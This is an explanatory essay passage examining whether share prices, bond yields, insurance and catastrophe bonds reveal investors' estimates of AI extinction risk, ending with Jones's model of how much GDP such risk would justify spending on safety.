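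Mowshowitz notes that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and its bonds will "perform identically". So will government bonds, gold and shares in other companies, so an investor who fears extinction can't escape the loss by selling Anthropic and buying something else.

Suppose that on some future date, if people are still alive, a holding of Anthropic shares will be worth $200 and a holding in a fund of other companies will be worth $100. Leaving out interest and other risks, the two are worth this much today:

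| Chance of extinction before that date | Anthropic shares | Other companies | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $200 | $100 | 2 |
| 10% | $180 | $90 | 2 |
| 50% | $100 | $50 | 2 |

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, give the general form of this argument. Let Y and Y′ be what two assets will pay on the same future date, and let M be how much investors today value a dollar received on that date, which varies with how the world turns out. The ratio of the two prices is

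V(Y) / V(Y′) = E[M·Y | M > 0] / E[M·Y′ | M > 0]

After extinction nobody has any use for money, so M is zero. The chance of survival multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so it cancels out. The result depends only on what investors expect in the futures where people survive.

The cancellation is exact only for assets that pay on the same date. Much of Anthropic's value lies in profits many years away, and the longer the wait for a payment, the more likely extinction is to come first. Under a standard formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the rate at which dividends grow. A permanent extinction risk of 1 per cent a year widens that gap by about one point. If a slow-growing company has a gap of 5 points, its share price falls from 20 times next year's dividend to 16.7 times, a drop of 17 per cent.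 If a fast-growing company has a gap of 2 points, its share price falls from 50 times to 33 times, a drop of 33 per cent. But a rise in interest rates would have the same effect, and either would lower the share price of every fast-growing company, so nobody could infer the extinction risk from Anthropic's price alone.

AI shares may also be expensive because they are a kind of insurance. Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models investors who buy them in case AI takes away their income. In the model, a 1 per cent yearly chance of such an upheaval roughly doubles the price of AI shares relative to their dividends, compared with other shares. If more of the upheavals are fatal, the premium shrinks, because AI shares pay off only in upheavals that people survive, and fewer of those are left. This does not contradict the ratio argument. Chen had AI agents write most of the paper and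 acknowledges an error in another of its results, but this result follows in one line from the model's equations.

Many of the warnings are about disasters that most people would survive, and the risk of such a disaster could lower Anthropic's share price relative to others. If investors saw a 5 per cent chance of a disaster that would ruin Anthropic but leave other companies unharmed, they should take about 5 per cent, or $88 billion, off its value. But the shares rose 65 per cent from their low on 25 November to their high eight days later, so a 5 per cent discount would be impossible to detect, just as a fair discount for the shuttle's seals would have been too small to detect among the daily movements of Thiokol's shares. Shareholders also can't lose more than they paid, so the discount would be the same whether the disaster cost everyone else $2 trillion or $20 trillion.

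The price is strong evidence that investors expect Anthropic to make enormous profits. Those profits would require very capable AI, which people who fear extinction also expect.

### Where the fear could show

Someone who thinks the world may end can still avoid part of the loss by spending money now instead of saving it. If enough people did this, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates to attract savings.

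Take Hubinger's 10 per cent over ten years. The yearly risk h, or hazard, that produces it solves

1 − (1 − h)^10 = 0.10

which gives h = 1.05 per cent. A lender who would accept 2 per cent interest in a world without this risk now has a 1.05 per cent chance each year of never getting any use from the money. To be as well off on average, the lender needs about 3.1 per cent. So in the simplest model, a belief in Hubinger's estimate adds roughly its yearly hazard to real interest rates, which are rates after inflation.

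Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, built an argument about AI on this logic. They start from the Ramsey rule, a standard equation for the real interest rate:

r = ρ + σg

Here ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they will not be alive, g is the growth rate of the economy, and σ measures how much people want to even out their spending over time. Extinction risk raises ρ. If AI instead made everyone rich, g would rise, and people who expect to be rich have little reason to save. With σ at 1 and ρ at 1 per cent, an increase in growth from 2 to 30 per cent a year would raise the real interest rate from 3 to 31 per cent.

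They then used a well-known forecast of when AI will transform the economy, which gave a yearly chance of 2 per cent at first and 4 per cent later. They assumed a 15 per cent chance that such AI would kill everyone and an 85 per cent chance that it would bring growth of 30 per cent. The model gave a 30-year real rate of 5.9 per cent, compared with 2.8 per cent without such AI. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or investors were badly wrong.

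Interest rates are a poor way to tell whether investors expect transformative AI to bring prosperity or extinction. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of extinction after transformative AI from zero to 100 per cent, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. High rates might therefore reflect either expectation. Low rates would be evidence against both, but only if several assumptions hold.

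One assumption is that the people who set bond prices have thought about the question. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices, crudely, as an average of investors' beliefs weighted by their wealth. If the holders of 5% of all wealth accepted Hubinger's estimate and everyone else ignored it, the rate would rise by only about 0.05 percentage points. By comparison, the 30-year real rate rose about two points in 2022 alone, which they attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks.

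Investors would also need a way to profit from correcting a wrong price. Someone who thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise, and Chow and colleagues estimated that at least $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds. But the bet pays only if other investors come to agree while there is still time to spend the winnings. If extinction came without warning, the bet would earn nothing. The investor could instead borrow and spend now, but few people can borrow for 30 years at close to the government's rate.

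Chow and colleagues mention, as evidence that markets are good at finding things out, that traders quickly singled out Thiokol after Challenger exploded. But a warning would have been useful only before the launch.

The link between extinction risk and saving has some indirect support. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Chow and colleagues found essentially no studies of interest rates and extinction risk itself. Their longer paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), reviews the main economic models and finds that a higher risk of death raises real rates in nearly all of them, except where people do not foresee it. The effect of growth is less certain. If AI might make some people much richer and others poorer, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers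 rates. Expecting a disaster that people survive can also lower rates, because savings would be especially valuable afterward, and this could hide the rise in rates caused by a belief in extinction.

In March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates had not reflected Silicon Valley's hopes for growth (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)).

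### What bonds did when new models came out

Interest rates depend on many things, so how they change around AI news may be more revealing than their level. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi looked at yields on US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. A bond's yield is the yearly return a buyer gets by holding it until it matures. Under the simple theory, yields should have risen if investors had taken each release as a sign that extinction or explosive growth was closer. Long-term yields instead fell, on average by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release.

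Many other things move bond yields, so Andrews and Farboodi tested how often such a fall would happen by chance. In one test they drew 5,000 sets of random dates from the same years and measured the changes around those. In another they kept the release dates and shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. They also split the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting site. After 17 of them, forecasters expected general AI sooner, and after the other 13 they expected it later. The table gives the chance of seeing changes at least as large if the releases had no effect, corrected for the number of bonds tested.

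| Releases | Trading days before and after | Random dates | Shifted yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 30 | 15 | 4% | 8% |
| All 30 | 30 | 13% | 15% |
| The 17 that brought forecasts forward | 15 | 0.7% | 3% |
| The 17 that brought forecasts forward | 30 | 4% | 12% |

The evidence is decent for the shorter period and for the 17 releases that looked like faster progress. It is weaker for the average fall in yields of more than 0.1 points, which covers all the releases over the longer period. More than half the dates are in 2025, so their periods overlap, and leaving out two or three carefully chosen dates can make the result for the 17 releases statistically insignificant. The 13 disappointing releases did not push yields up, which does not fit easily with a simple explanation in either direction.

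Andrews and Farboodi also used the ratio argument. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the odds of extinction alone would not change the ratio of their prices. The ratio did change for bonds with maturities of about nine years or more, so investors must have changed their minds about something else as well, perhaps inflation.

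It is still unclear what investors changed their minds about. In the simplest model, the average release lowered the yearly growth they expected by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme event (extinction, or such abundance that money stops mattering) by 0.098 points, or did some of each. Both explanations are hard to believe. Over 30 releases, the second implies a total fall of 2.9 points in the yearly chance. Unless investors' estimate rose again between releases, they must have started with at least a 25 per cent chance of such an event within ten years.

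Two other explanations rely on greater demand for safe assets, and neither requires investors to have become more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction. In Maresca's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI makes shareholders rich, while people who hold safe bonds worry about their incomes and want more of these bonds. The safe interest rate can then fall to nearly zero even as growth rises from 2 to 11 per cent a year. The economist Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI's gains go to wealthy people, who save more of what they get.

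A third group of economists thinks that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi found little support for this, because the price of insuring against a US government default hardly moved around the releases. The kind of model may also matter. They report that Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. None of the explanations above obviously accounts for that difference.

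If Maresca or Caballero is right, low interest rates are much weaker evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues thought. The bond studies are some evidence that investors take AI's effect on the whole economy seriously, but they do not show what investors think of Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate.

### Making somebody put a price on it

If existing prices show so little, governments and companies could try to create more informative ones, most obviously through insurance. But Anthropic told investors that the losses from a catastrophe might be too large for any single insurer to cover, and potentially too large for "the insurance industry in the aggregate."

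Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Such a clause usefully warns the customer, but it also means the premium no longer reflects AI risk. Other insurers are selling AI cover. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and in 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began covering losses from faulty chatbots and similar tools through the start-up Armilla. These policies should produce many small claims, which should help insurers set better prices. They will learn much less about catastrophes, just as years of pump repairs did not show nuclear insurers how often a core would melt.

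A government could require developers to insure against harm to outsiders, and an insurer with its own money at stake would have a reason to demand audits. The developer's incentive to reduce risk would depend heavily on how much cover the law required. For the $10 billion firm with a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, a requirement to carry $50 billion of cover would add an expected $50 million a year to its costs. Halving the risk would save it about $25 million in premiums, less than the $100 million the safety measure cost. The law would have to require around $200 billion of cover for the savings to match the cost of the measure, whereas private insurers offer $500 million for a nuclear site.

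Compulsory insurance could also keep out small competitors, and an insurer that can't judge the risk might charge a safe developer as much as a reckless one. If the government promised to pay the largest claims, as it did for nuclear reactors in 1957, insurance would be easier to buy, but insurers would again put no price on the largest risks.

Anthropic's offering has made the company better able to compensate victims. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to Mowshowitz, and has since sold about $105 billion of new shares. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and victims might have to compete with the suppliers for whatever money was left. The company's market value would be little help because it would collapse when victims needed compensation.

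Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put up, say, $1 billion, which is held in safe assets. If a specified disaster happens, the money goes to the insured party. Otherwise the investors get it back with extra interest. If a bond for AI disasters paid 2 percentage points a year more than a government bond, investors who demanded at least a fair return would have to believe the chance of disaster was less than 2 per cent a year. Anyone could follow that price without reading a safety report. The insurer Beazley sold a catastrophe bond for cyberattacks in January 2023, though it raised only $45 million.

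Somebody would have to define the disaster, and proving that an AI system caused a cyberattack could take years. A bond that paid out whenever losses passed a set amount, regardless of cause, would not require that proof, but it would no longer measure AI risk in particular. The extra interest also compensates investors for bearing risk, so it gives only an upper limit on the probability of disaster. The difference between the bond's yield and the government bond's would not reflect the risk of extinction, because both bonds would be worthless afterwards.

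### How much the risk would justify spending

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million, in place of a market price. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, more than a year's GDP per person.

The sum worth spending also depends on how much safety the money buys. Jones's condition for the best share of GDP to spend, s, is

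s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1 per cent for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 1.8 per cent.

Jones's full model gives larger answers. It assumes a single 1 per cent risk of extinction over the next decade, half of which spending could remove, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that part. If future generations are given no weight, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years. If the risk is 0.5 per cent, this falls to 8.3 per cent. Andrew Leigh quoted a different result, of more than 8 per cent, which is Jones's average over many simulations with different assumptions.

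Jones cites the survey medians of 5 and 10 per cent as a reason to take the risk seriously but uses much lower figures himself. The table uses other people's estimates in his equation and keeps his other assumptions. The tournament forecasts run to 2100, so the table spreads them evenly over the decades.

| Source of the estimate | Risk over ten years | Worthwhile spending, share of GDP per year |
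| --- | --- | --- |
| Hubinger, at 10% | 10% | about 40% |
| Jones's main case | 1% | 15.8% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | 0.38% | about 5% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | 0.05% | nothing |

In this model, no spending is worthwhile if the risk is below about 0.24 per cent. Worthwhile spending therefore ranges from nothing to two-fifths of the economy, depending on whose risk estimate a government believes, and neither feedback nor market prices can show which estimate is right. Spreading the risk evenly over time may also understate the near-term risk, if the danger is greatest in the years when people first build very powerful AI.

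The model is just as sensitive to how much risk safety spending removes. If spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the best amount to spend is zero, even at Jones's 1 per cent. Researchers who test alignment methods are better placed to judge the effect of spending than the chance of extinction. But they have never had close to 15.8 per cent of GDP to spend, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for superintelligence makes it hard to say what the money would buy.
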